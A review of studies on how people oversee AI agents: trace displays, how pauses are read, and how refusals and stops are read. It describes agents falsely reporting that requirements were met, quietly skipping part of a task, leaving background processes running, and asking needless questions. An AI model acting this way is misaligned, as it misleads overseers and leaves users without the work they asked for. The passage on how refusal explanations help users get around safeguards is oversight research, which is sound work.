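Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the original display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that they rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The new display helped people catch errors sooner, but it did not help them catch more.

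Participants' confidence also became less informative about whether the answer they accepted was right. With the original display, confidence averaged 5.05 among those who accepted a right answer and 3.64 among those who accepted a wrong one, so low confidence was some reason to check an answer again. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so people were about equally confident either way.

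The researchers suggest that the green check marks may have contributed. They made the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the display still showed a check mark.

#### What twelve participants can show

Each confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study does not rule out that the display helps or hurts. The interval for speed also includes zero.

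The interval for confidence after a missed error only just excludes zero, and this is one of several comparisons the researchers made. It rests on 22 judgements, which the calculation treats as independent even though the same person could contribute more than one. The result justifies a larger study, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much false confidence the display causes.

The participants were also unusual in that they worked for a technology firm and had used agents before. *Looks Fine to Me* explores how oversight varies with programming experience. The participants knew that their job was to check the answer, and many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. People would probably check less carefully in everyday life, and one participant said they "can shut [their] brain off" when using such systems.

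A study this small can still reveal that a problem exists and how it arises. Three of the six people missed an estimated price, which is enough to show that a full trace does not prevent this mistake, even among experienced users. The study cannot show how often the public would make the mistake, or whether people would also make it with a coding agent.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a different interface, HANSEL, with 14 participants from a university. HANSEL picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and lets the user interact with them, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. Participants had to submit the correct answer to each task by accepting the agent's answer or replacing it. The comparison display showed the agent's answer and links to its sources, and both displays included a step-by-step trace.

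Participants who succeeded took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. Average confidence across both correct and incorrect answers was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it. Participants submitted the correct answer 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it.

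HANSEL may improve accuracy by too little for such a small study to detect. But some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

### Finding out what the agent did

Better displays have produced clearer gains when researchers asked people what happened during a run. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that visually separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, shows how long it spent on each activity and lets users preview its files. They compared it with the standard dashboard for the same agent, Hermes.

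Eight participants each examined two runs, one with each interface. In one run, the agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it worked on improving the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. For each run, participants answered 14 or 15 questions about what the agent did overall, how it used its time, the files it produced, the commands it ran and any technical problems.

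Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of that difference. Both differences were statistically significant.

Participants had five minutes to explore each interface beforehand, and the quiz included guidance on where to find the relevant information. This was a sensible way to reduce the effect of unfamiliarity, but it meant the quiz tested whether people could look up facts. A user checking an agent's work doesn't normally get a list of questions or directions to the answers. Someone could correctly report which files an agent created without realising that one of them contains a mistake.

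In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) asked people to identify risky actions by personal computer-use agents, which can change files, install software and run commands on a user's own machine. In interviews with 16 people, participants were often unsure whether they could tell what such an agent had changed. Some worried that even after uninstalling the agent, they would not know what it had left behind.

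Peng and Li then designed AgentTrace, an interface with five views: a timeline, the files and other resources the agent touched, the permissions it used, the reason for each action, and the changes that remained afterwards. The last view might show that an agent had left a program running in the background even though the task was complete.

Twelve new participants examined three invented runs. In the first, an agent asked to get a Python project working installed extra software and edited settings that affected other programs. In the second, the agent installed a third-party add-on. In the third, it completed its task but opened a network port and left behind a background process or scheduled task. Participants saw each run both in AgentTrace and as a chat-style summary with a simplified log.

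| Measure | Summary and simplified log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for planning what to check or undo, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Participants' rating of their own understanding, out of 7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

With the summary, participants could usually tell that the task had succeeded, but they often missed its side effects. When asked how they would clean up, they gave vague answers such as "I would uninstall it". With AgentTrace, they more often named specific settings, packages or scheduled tasks. Here, people both felt they understood more and performed better, although they still missed about a quarter of the risky actions.

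These gains may be larger than AgentTrace would achieve in normal use. The study compared it with a simplified log rather than a full trace, so participants may have benefited from more information as well as a better layout. They also saw each scenario twice. Peng and Li varied the order, but participants could still remember what they learned the first time.

The interface was a mockup, and the researchers chose the risky actions themselves. A working version would need to detect risky changes automatically, including those made by scripts the agent ran, and distinguish the few important changes from many harmless ones.

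They also report an improvement in "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how well the agent behaved. But they measured it by asking participants to rate their own judgement. To show that trust had become better calibrated, they would need to compare each person's trust with whether the agent had acted safely.

### Showing where each result came from

These displays mostly present an agent's actions in order. In *AGENTTRAILS*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) argue that this order can hide which steps depend on each other. An agent may use a file it created 20 steps earlier, while two neighbouring steps may be unrelated.

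Their system turns a trace into a provenance graph, which shows where each piece of data came from and what the agent used it for. Each tool call and each piece of data is a point on the graph. An arrow from a tool call to a file means the call produced the file, and an arrow from the file to another call means the later call used it.

Logs rarely record these connections, so AgentTrails reconstructs them. It first looks for exact matches, such as a filename that appears in the result of one call and the input of a later one. It then looks for weaker clues, such as shared values or search terms, and a language model suggests changes to the draft graph. The system keeps exact matches separate from connections the model inferred, so a reader can see which are less certain.

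In one demonstration, an agent calculated a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph showed several physical constants leading into one intermediate value, which the agent used in two further calculations before combining the results. If that value was wrong, a reader could follow the arrows to see which later results it affected.

A graph like this might have exposed the guess in the aquarium task, because no arrow would have led to the youth price from a web page. But it might also make a flawed calculation look well organised, as the flowchart seems to have done. Wu and colleagues demonstrate AgentTrails on two examples and have marked 234 connections in 10 traces by hand to test how accurately it reconstructs them. They report no tests of whether the graphs help people.

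### Too much detail or too little

A full trace often contains the information needed to find a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of the failed runs in its sample contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The study did not test human readers, but they would have to find the same evidence among everything else in the trace.

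Zhang and colleagues examined 96 browser runs. The runs averaged about 12 steps, only three of which were needed to check the answer. The rest included loading pages, scrolling, failed attempts and searches that led nowhere. Two researchers spent about 20 hours labelling the runs. Several of the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skip the agent's reasoning or give up on it because it takes too much time or attention.

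A summary is quicker to read, but it may leave out the detail that contains the mistake. "Searched for student apartments and sorted them by price" would be accurate for the agent that searched in the wrong city. Adding "in Highland Park" would reveal the mistake, but whoever designs the summary has to know in advance to include the location. In another run, the important detail might be the date, the currency or a box that the agent didn't tick.

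Software can try to select the important parts of a trace. HANSEL's language model selected about 86% of the pages that the researchers considered necessary for checking an answer. HANSEL also leaves out abandoned plans and pages that the agent could not open, which removes a lot of clutter, but a blocked page might be the reason the agent had to guess.

A lack of evidence can be useful. In one run, an agent said which wheelchair-accessible bar was closest to a museum in Philadelphia without looking it up. HANSEL would have no supporting pages to show for that answer, which should prompt the user to check it.

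The combined display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study keeps the full trace and lets readers reach it through the checklist, so no single level of detail has to suit everyone. Readers still have to open and examine the supporting passages. One participant expected to check only some of the requirements in everyday use because there were too many, but still liked having the others there.

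## What do people take a pause to mean?

Someone who watches an agent work, rather than reading its trace afterwards, also has to interpret the pauses between actions. Pauses that look the same can have at least five causes, which call for different responses.

| Cause | What is happening | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model computation | The model is producing text that the interface may not show | Wait |
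| Slow tool | A program the agent called, such as a long set of tests, has not finished | Wait |
| Network congestion | The request is queuing behind other people's requests | Wait, or try again later |
| Waiting for approval | The software is holding a tool call until the user permits it | Approve or deny the call |
| Stalled process | A program has stopped making progress and will never return a result | Stop it and check what it completed |

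Model computation is the cause of a pause most likely to reflect how hard the problem is, whereas congestion may have nothing to do with the user's request. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a website where the French government lets the public compare chatbots. Until October 2026, because of a server fault, one model's slow answer held up every other visitor's request, so even a question about the capital of France could be delayed by a stranger's question to a different model.

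An agent that has stopped to ask a question or decline a task can look paused if the user does not see its message.

### What a delay is evidence for

Bayes' rule applies to delays as it does to actions. To compare two possible causes, the observer multiplies the odds they gave beforehand by how much more likely the delay is under one cause than under the other:

P(hard problem | delay) / P(busy server | delay) = [P(delay | hard problem) / P(delay | busy server)] × [P(hard problem) / P(busy server)]

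Suppose a 20-second delay has a probability of 0.5 if the problem is hard and also 0.5 if the server is busy. The fraction in the first brackets is then 1. If these are the only two possibilities, an observer who gave "hard problem" a probability of 0.6 before the delay should still give it 0.6 afterwards, because the delay is not evidence for one cause over the other.

The delay does become informative if the observer also considers a third possibility under which it would be unlikely. Suppose the observer initially gives "hard problem" a probability of 0.2, "busy server" 0.2 and "nothing unusual" 0.6, and delays this long happen only 5% of the time when nothing is unusual. After the delay, the first two probabilities each rise to 0.43. The observer now has good reason to think something is slowing the agent down, but still no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. Someone who had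 never thought of the server would put "hard problem" at 0.77, because it is the only unusual cause they considered.

The length of a pause can help to distinguish a working agent from a stalled one. A stalled process stays silent for good, while a working one becomes less likely to be silent with every second that passes. If pauses in normal work follow an exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times, with an average of m seconds, then:

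P(still silent after t seconds | working) = exp(−t / m)

Suppose pauses average 30 seconds and the observer initially puts the probability of a stall at 0.05. That probability rises to 0.13 after 30 seconds of silence, 0.28 after a minute and 0.74 after two minutes. An observer who expected pauses to average 5 seconds would reach 0.74 after 20 seconds.

The action just before the pause is another clue to what it means. Several minutes of silence are normal after an agent starts a long set of tests, but silence after a command to delete files is a reason to check for an approval prompt.

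### Effort or incompetence?

Research on slow software has produced two competing explanations of how people interpret a delay. One is that they take it as a sign of effort and think better of the result, and the other is that they think the software is struggling.

The best-known evidence for the first account comes from *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011). The title refers to people valuing a service more when they see signs of work on their behalf, even if the results are identical. In one experiment, 266 people searched for flights on a simulated travel website, which showed the same flights either immediately or after a wait of 10 to 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw which sites the service was searching and the fares it was finding.

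People who could see the search rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. But ratings tended to fall as the wait grew longer, so people were crediting the visible work rather than the time.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slower one, then chose between them. When the slower site showed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

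Buell and Norton also varied whether the service was said to search 3 sites or 36. All 116 participants in this experiment waited 30 seconds. They noticed the difference in the number of sites, but it had no statistically significant effect on how much they valued the service. The experiment was small, though, and showing the search raised ratings more with 36 sites (from 4.47 to 5.16) than with 3 (from 4.44 to 4.65), so the amount of work may matter a little.

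Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people thought an algorithm's slow predictions were less accurate than its fast ones, but thought the opposite of a colleague's predictions. In two experiments, about 600 people imagined having to predict students' success or a product's sales with help from either a colleague or an algorithm. They read that each prediction had arrived quickly or slowly, in phrases such as "immediately" or "after a long pause".

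A further experiment with 486 people suggests why. Participants believed a slow prediction had taken more effort, whether a person or an algorithm had made it. But 81% thought predicting sales was difficult for a person, while 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. They gave a colleague credit for the extra effort, rating slow predictions at 4.85 out of 7 for accuracy and fast ones at 3.34. They rated the algorithm's slow predictions at 4.69 and its fast ones at 4.91.

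That penalty is small, but these participants only read about delays, and it may grow with experience. When 236 people judged twelve football predictions from an algorithm that was always fast or always slow, ratings of the slow one fell from 4.33 on the first prediction to 3.96 on the last, while ratings of the fast one hardly changed (4.77 to 4.74).

Efendić and colleagues also ran two versions of an experiment in which they told people how difficult each prediction was. Taking predictions by colleagues and by algorithms together, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one version and about the same in the other. Difficulty may also help explain why Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, reached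 the opposite conclusion about algorithms. They were interested in important decisions, such as whether to grant parole, which people may not consider easy for a computer.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Buell and Norton's participants also disliked waits that didn't show the work being done. In one experiment, they rated the instant service at 4.76 and the same service with a 30-second progress bar at 3.82. People seem to forgive slow software if they can see it working or believe the task needs the time. A silent pause shows no work, so a user's reaction to it probably depends a good deal on how hard they think the agent's task is.

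### A delay with no extra work behind it

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants use a chatbot for three tasks, which involved either creating something, such as a slogan, or giving advice, such as helping a colleague who struggled to focus at home. The chatbot gave real answers, and each participant had to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every answer to begin.

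The researchers' software requested each answer immediately, held it back until the delay was over, and then displayed it at the same pace for everyone. A longer delay therefore didn't mean that more work had gone into the answer. Participants saw only a pulsing cursor while they waited.

Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 2-second group also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 versus 6.44). These differences are modest. The delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance or trust, or on how many requests people sent.

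Many participants did not notice a delay, including almost a fifth of those who waited 20 seconds each time. Tan and colleagues asked how the delay had affected the 140 who did notice it. About 45% said it had made little or no difference, about 31% described the chatbot as thinking or processing, and 14% suspected technical trouble. One person who waited 20 seconds said the delay "made me question if my internet cut off".

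People were asked about the delay's influence, not its cause, so some may have had an explanation they didn't mention. Still, the people who said the chatbot was thinking outnumbered those who suspected a fault by about two to one. In fact, a timer caused the delay. People who blamed their connection were also wrong, but they correctly placed the cause outside the model.

Concerns about a fault were most common after the longest waits. Bayes' rule would predict this if people start out believing that the chatbot is working and gradually come to suspect that it has stalled. A few people also changed how they worked. One put as much information as possible into each request to avoid waiting for a second answer.

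### The same answer, shown at once or written out

A chatbot's answer usually appears a few words at a time, as the model writes it. A cost-saving measure by compar:IA let Chen and colleagues test whether this matters.

On the site, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one or call it a tie. From March 2026, the site kept a store of recent answers. If a model had already answered the same opening request, the software randomly chose whether to request a new answer from it or replay a stored one. Because the choice was random, visitors who saw a replay should have been much like those who saw a new answer to the same request. The researchers found that the visitors were similar and the answers almost the same length.

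The designers added pauses to make replays look like ordinary answers, but a fault cut the pauses short. A typical replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

Among the 1,005 votes that picked a winner, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. Visitors could also attach labels to their votes, and they were less likely to call a replayed answer complete and more likely to call it superficial or incorrect.

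The wording of the answers does not explain this result. Chen and colleagues had votes on 265 stored texts both from visitors who watched the text appear and from others who saw it all at once. The same texts won 57% of decisive votes when visitors watched them appear and 29% when visitors saw them all at once. This comparison is not random, since a text had to appear as a new answer before the site could replay it, but the gap is close to the one from the random draw.

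Part of the penalty may come from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that is still appearing. A replay beside a new answer was 3.0 percentage points less likely to receive a thumbs-up than a new answer beside another new answer. When both answers were replays, the difference was 1.4 points. People may assume that less work went into an answer that appears all at once, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually. We cannot tell from the votes which explanation is right.

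If people like to watch an answer appear, they might like a slower one even more. To test this, Chen and colleagues looked at new answers that took longer than usual for the model and the amount of text. An unusual question might also slow an answer, so they focused on delays due to congestion, which they estimated from how slowly the same model was answering other visitors that day.

These delays did not detectably raise the chance of winning. The estimated effect of doubling the wait ranged from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. Longer waits seemed to discourage people from continuing. Across 324,029 conversations, 23.1% of visitors asked a second question, and doubling the wait lowered this by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The researchers found a similar effect in about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from everyday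 use, although people also stop asking when they have what they need.

Tan and colleagues found that a delay made answers seem more thoughtful, whereas Chen and colleagues found no benefit from waiting. The studies changed different parts of the wait. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word but kept the pace of the text the same. In Chen and colleagues' work, the replays on compar:IA showed the text all at once instead of gradually, and congestion lengthened the total time to the last word.

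The websites also worked differently. On compar:IA, neither answer appears until both models have begun, so a late first word from one model delays both and gives the visitor no reason to prefer either. The typical answer there took 20 seconds to finish, while Tan and colleagues found no further gain in how thoughtful answers seemed beyond a 9-second delay. It is quite possible that a short wait before an answer makes it seem more considered and that a long one adds nothing.

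### Filling the wait with visible thinking

Many chatbots now display text about their "thinking" while the user waits. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested such displays with 234 people, who asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. For five seconds before the advice, one group saw a statement that the chatbot aimed to be supportive, and another saw one that it would rely on expert knowledge. A third group saw no statement.

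A language model wrote these statements and was instructed to describe the chatbot's values, not its actual reply. The instructions for writing the advice were the same for all three groups. The statements people saw therefore did not record how the chatbot reached its answer.

The display affected their opinions anyway. People who saw the supportive statement rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 for those who saw nothing. The expert statement raised ratings of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. Neither statement significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed.

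Participants often described the five-second pause as effort. One said of the expert version that "it was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". Others felt let down because the display had led them to expect better advice than they got, and one was irritated that it took so long.

The group that saw no display apparently had no five-second wait either, so comparing the other groups with it cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of the delay. The words did matter, because the two displays lasted equally long, yet the supportive one scored 49.1 for emotional responsiveness and the expert one 39.2.

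### Pauses in agents that use tools

These experiments tested chatbots, websites and prediction algorithms, and none asked people to identify why a tool-using agent had paused. Tan and colleagues leave agents to future research, and suggest that when a task runs in the background for minutes or hours, how the software presents a delay may matter more than its length.

Someone waiting for a chatbot also has less to decide than someone waiting for an agent. If they believe the chatbot is thinking hard when the server is just busy, they may overrate the answer, but they were right to wait either way. A user who believes a paused agent is thinking hard may wait ten minutes without noticing that it can't continue until they respond to an approval prompt.

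The opposite mistake is to interrupt an agent that is working normally. Suppose that interrupting it would lose 10 minutes of progress, and that waiting any longer for a stalled one would waste 5 minutes. The user should interrupt when:

P(stalled) × 5 > P(working) × 10

This means waiting until the probability of a stall is above two-thirds. If pauses average 30 seconds, as in the earlier example, the probability is 0.28 after one minute, so the user should keep waiting, and 0.74 after two minutes, so the user should interrupt. A user who wrongly expected pauses to average 5 seconds would interrupt after 20 seconds, when the true probability of a stall was only about 0.09.

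Anthropic groups slow and hanging agents together in its figures on Claude Code interruptions, so the figures do not show how often an interrupted agent had stalled rather than just needed more time.

To measure this directly, researchers could create pauses of equal length with each of the five causes, ask people what was happening and what they would do next, and compare the answers with the action log. If the causes were equally common, guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. Recording confidence separately would show whether people who feel sure that an agent is "thinking" are right more often than those who say they don't know.

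## What do people take a refusal or a stop to mean?

A pause ends when the agent acts again. After a refusal or a stop, the agent usually does nothing more until someone responds, so the user has to work out what kind of response the agent needs.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email September's invoices to 40 customers. An hour later the agent is idle, and some or all of the customers have no invoice. At least six things could have happened.

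| Type of stop | In this example | Record it leaves | Likely misreading | Cost of the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will not act | The agent suspects the invoices are fraudulent | A message, often with no failed call | A technical fault | The user sends them by hand and misses a valid warning |
| Cannot act | The files are too large to attach | A failed call and an error | Unwillingness | The user rewords the request, which doesn't help |
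| Is not permitted to act | The company blocks emails to outside addresses | A denied call | The agent's own objection | The user argues with the agent instead of asking an administrator |
| Needs an answer | There are two versions of each invoice | A question | A refusal, or a finished task | The task waits indefinitely |
| Believes it has finished | The emails are still in the drafts folder | Successful calls and a claim of success | A finished task | No customer receives an invoice |
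| Has quietly done less | The agent skipped nine customers with no address on file | 31 successful calls and nothing about the rest | A finished task | Nine customers never pay |

These differences affect what the user can do. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) distinguishes deliberate non-compliance from malfunction and recommends that the person giving a command be able to override a deliberate objection. An override would not help if files are too large to attach.

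The types can also overlap. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether robots hold back when they should not act, includes requests to put a chair inside a mug and to fetch the user's favourite snack. The chair won't fit whatever the user says, but the user could solve the other problem by naming the snack. A request for "the warm cup" has features of both. The robot cannot see temperature, but a person who touched the cups could tell it which one to take.

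### "Cannot" and "will not"

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five questions a robot should answer before it accepts a command, each of which calls for a different explanation if it leads to a refusal. Does the robot know how to do the task? Is it physically able to? Can it do the task now? Does its role oblige it to obey this person? Would the action break a rule, such as a rule against causing harm?

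They demonstrated part of this with a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface. When the operator told it to walk forward, it replied that it could not, because there was no support ahead. The operator repeated the command, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The operator then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this and walked forward at the next command.

The robot stayed still after each of the first two commands, but for different reasons. After the first, it adopted the goal of walking forward, then abandoned it when its sonar detected no surface ahead. By the second command it had stored that fact, so its rules about harm blocked the goal from the start. Someone watching without sound would have seen no difference.

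The robot also used "cannot" loosely, since it was physically able to walk off the edge. People often say "I can't" when they mean "I won't" or "I'm not allowed to", so a user can't rely on the word to identify the type of stop.

A refusal's tone can further blur the distinction between reluctance and inability. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate that exceeds its rated capacity. One possible reply expresses worry that someone could get hurt. Another says that the robot can't lift the crate safely but could bring a dolly. Both replies have the same cause, but the first sounds like reluctance and the second like inability. The scenario's questionnaire covers trust, blame and whether the response was appropriate, but not why the robot refused.

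### What a question can conceal

Coding agents seem to stop to ask questions much more often than to object. Anthropic found that Claude Code often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for missing access, or to get approval. These five reasons account for 92% of the stops in the sample, and none is an objection to the task.

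Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. In a separate post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic says an agent should find out what it can for itself but ask about preferences and intentions that only the user can settle.

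A question does not always mean that the agent only lacks a detail. *CATWAY* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether a robot should act, ask or refuse, gives a language model costs like these:

| Robot's choice | Request is clear and permitted | Request is ambiguous | Robot is unable to do it | Request is unsafe or not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
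| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot knows that a request is either clear and permitted or not permitted at all, and let *p* be the probability that it is not permitted. The expected costs are:

- act: 20p
- ask: 1 × (1 − p) + 2p = 1 + p
- refuse: 4 × (1 − p)

Asking has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is between about 0.05 and 0.6. The robot would therefore ask the user both when it rated the request as almost certainly fine and when it rated it as probably forbidden.

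The wording of a clarifying question can give a false impression of what a robot is willing to do. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) deals with this problem in commands that are both ambiguous and wrong. If a user tells an agent to delete a complaint before an auditor sees it, and the agent asks "Which complaint?", the user may reasonably conclude that it has no objection. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, cite evidence that such questions can have a bad influence on bystanders as well as on the person giving the command.

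### How people react to chatbot refusals

Most user studies of AI refusals involve chatbots. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate eight responses each. The requests sounded harmless, but the researchers gave participants a motive to imagine. A person asking for classic jokes, for example, might want them for a light-hearted book or as material for offending people. The chatbot either answered in full or used one of four kinds of refusal:

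- a bare refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of related information
- partial help, which was deliberately vague and never mentioned refusing

People preferred full answers and liked bare refusals least, whatever motive they were asked to imagine. Partial help lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Responses that gave a reason or offered related information fell in between, and giving a reason did slightly better, particularly on transparency.

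People therefore most liked the kind of refusal that didn't look like one. A chatbot user who gets a vague answer can see that it lacks detail and ask for more. But when an agent emails only 31 of 40 invoices, the user may see no sign that anything is missing, and so have no reason to ask about the other nine. Briggs and colleagues warn that a robot that appears to accept a request but doesn't carry it out gives people a false idea of how it behaves, and can lose their trust once they find out.

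*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with true and false answers. The researchers showed 599 people 18 questions each, on topics such as health and law, with responses they had prepared in advance. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. The refusals either gave no reason or said that the system had found conflicting information or too little relevant information.

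Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. When there were two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When there were four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. People who generally disliked uncertainty gave systems that refused lower overall ratings.

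Participants did not rate the system's answers as more accurate when it occasionally refused to answer. This suggests that they did not take a refusal as a sign that the system answers only when it is sure. That inference would have been wrong in this experiment, because half of the answers were false however often the system refused.

#### The stated reason and the actual one

The reasons given in these experiments were not a chatbot's actual reasons for refusing. Nahar and colleagues decided in advance which questions would get a refusal, then attached one of the two reasons, and participants reacted similarly to both. Zheng and colleagues had a model write a refusal of each kind for every request. The results show that people like to receive a reason, but they might like a false one just as much.

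Neither study asked participants why they thought the chatbot had refused. No study seems to have asked users why a software agent refused or stopped and then compared their answers with the actual cause.

*Beyond Compliance* (2026), which looks at how refusals might help creative writers, notes that researchers studying the stated reasons for refusals have concentrated on ethical rules and gaps in a model's training data, and have paid little attention to reasons specific to the user's field. An agent would give a reason specific to the user's field if it said it was holding back an invoice because the tax number was missing.

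### Explaining a stop without words

The closest test of whether people can tell what caused a stop comes from robotics. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements to show both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. For example, if a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps its gripper on the cup and raises its elbow, as if straining.

Their software calculates the movement that the gripper would have made if the task had been possible, then looks for a way to imitate it with the elbow, shoulder and base. It scores the movement of each of these parts as:

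score = distance moved × intended distance × (cos θ)ᵏ

Here θ is the angle between the part's movement and the intended movement of the gripper, and *k* sets how much direction matters. The researchers used *k* = 3 for the movements they tested. At that setting, an elbow that moves at 60 degrees to the intended direction scores an eighth as much as one that moves the same distance in the intended direction. The software looks for a smooth movement with a high total score, while keeping the gripper in place and avoiding collisions.

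In the main experiment, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup, opening a locked cabinet or pushing an immovable shelf. Half saw the new movements. The others saw an existing signal for a problem, in which the robot backed away from the point of failure and returned to it three times.

With the new movements, 95% of participants picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failures. The new movements also helped participants identify why the robot had stopped, improving the average rank of the correct cause from 3.02 to 1.98. The possible causes included the correct one, a lack of strength, a mechanical or software failure, not knowing how to do the task, and waiting for permission.

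If participants ranked all five causes, random guessing would give an average rank of 3, so they learned almost nothing about the cause from the repeated failures. The average of 1.98 understates how well participants did, because "not strong enough" was also a reasonable explanation for a robot that couldn't lift a cup. The researchers didn't expect the movements to show whether the cup was too heavy or the robot too weak.

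The method works only when a physical obstacle stops the gripper from moving. It can't show that a robot failed to see an item or objects to the task. A software agent has no body to gesture with, and a failed click may look the same whether a page is broken or the user's account lacks permission.

People may also act on a refusal without understanding it. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants told a robot to knock down towers of drink cans. The robot protested when told to knock down the red tower, which participants had just seen it finish building. If they insisted, it showed signs of distress and complied only after three repeated requests.

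Nearly all participants responded to the protest by choosing another tower, except those who had left the red tower until last. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of objections. The protest clearly influenced them, but they might have thought that the robot was upset, that it would never comply (which was false), or that another tower would be easier.

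### What users want at a difficult step

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Cheng, Liang and colleagues at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University asked 20 employees of a large technology company what they wanted from an agent that operates websites. Participants typed requests, watched the cursor move and could interrupt at any time, while a researcher in another room secretly played the agent. They either booked holiday accommodation or shopped online, and the researchers built an ambiguous request, two kinds of failure and two kinds of risk into the tasks.

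In one task, the agent got stuck in a loop because the option the participant had asked for was unavailable. Many participants interrupted it. One wanted to tell it to stop looking for a yellow product and move on. Another thought the agent should say that it couldn't find the option and offer alternatives. The user could then choose how to proceed.

In another task, the agent chose the wrong option but otherwise ran normally. Participants said they could easily miss such a mistake if they weren't watching, and wanted the agent to notify them. But an agent can only do this if it detects the mistake.

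Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible. One was happy for it to log in and enter payment details, as long as it stopped just before the final click. Another thought people would eventually let an agent pay for a pizza without hesitating, but not for something expensive. One participant also found it "a bit scary" when the agent was about to start a voice call with a customer representative, and wanted a chance to agree first.

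Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study disagreed about ambiguous requests. Some wanted the agent to make a sensible guess if a wrong one would do little harm. Others wanted it to stop, especially if they were still exploring their options. One worried that if the agent picked a product, they might never learn about another with a similar name. The same stop could therefore seem careful to one user and unnecessary to another. The study did not test whether participants would have understood such a stop.

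### How much of the reason should an agent disclose?

One participant in that study wanted agents to say whether they were "not able" or "not allowed" to do something. Saying only this would reveal less than a full explanation, which may be an advantage when the user has bad intentions.

A detailed reason can show someone how to get round a refusal. If an agent says it won't send a file because the file contains the word "confidential", the user can delete the word and try again. In Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration, the operator learned why the robot objected and removed the objection by making a promise. If the promise was honest, it cleared up a misunderstanding, but a dishonest operator could have used the same explanation to choose an effective lie.

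Disclosing only the type of stop avoids much of this problem. An honest user who reads "I'm not allowed to send these" can ask an administrator, and one who reads "I couldn't attach the files" can make the files smaller. Neither message reveals which words or patterns set off a safeguard. Saying that nine invoices remain unsent reveals even less.

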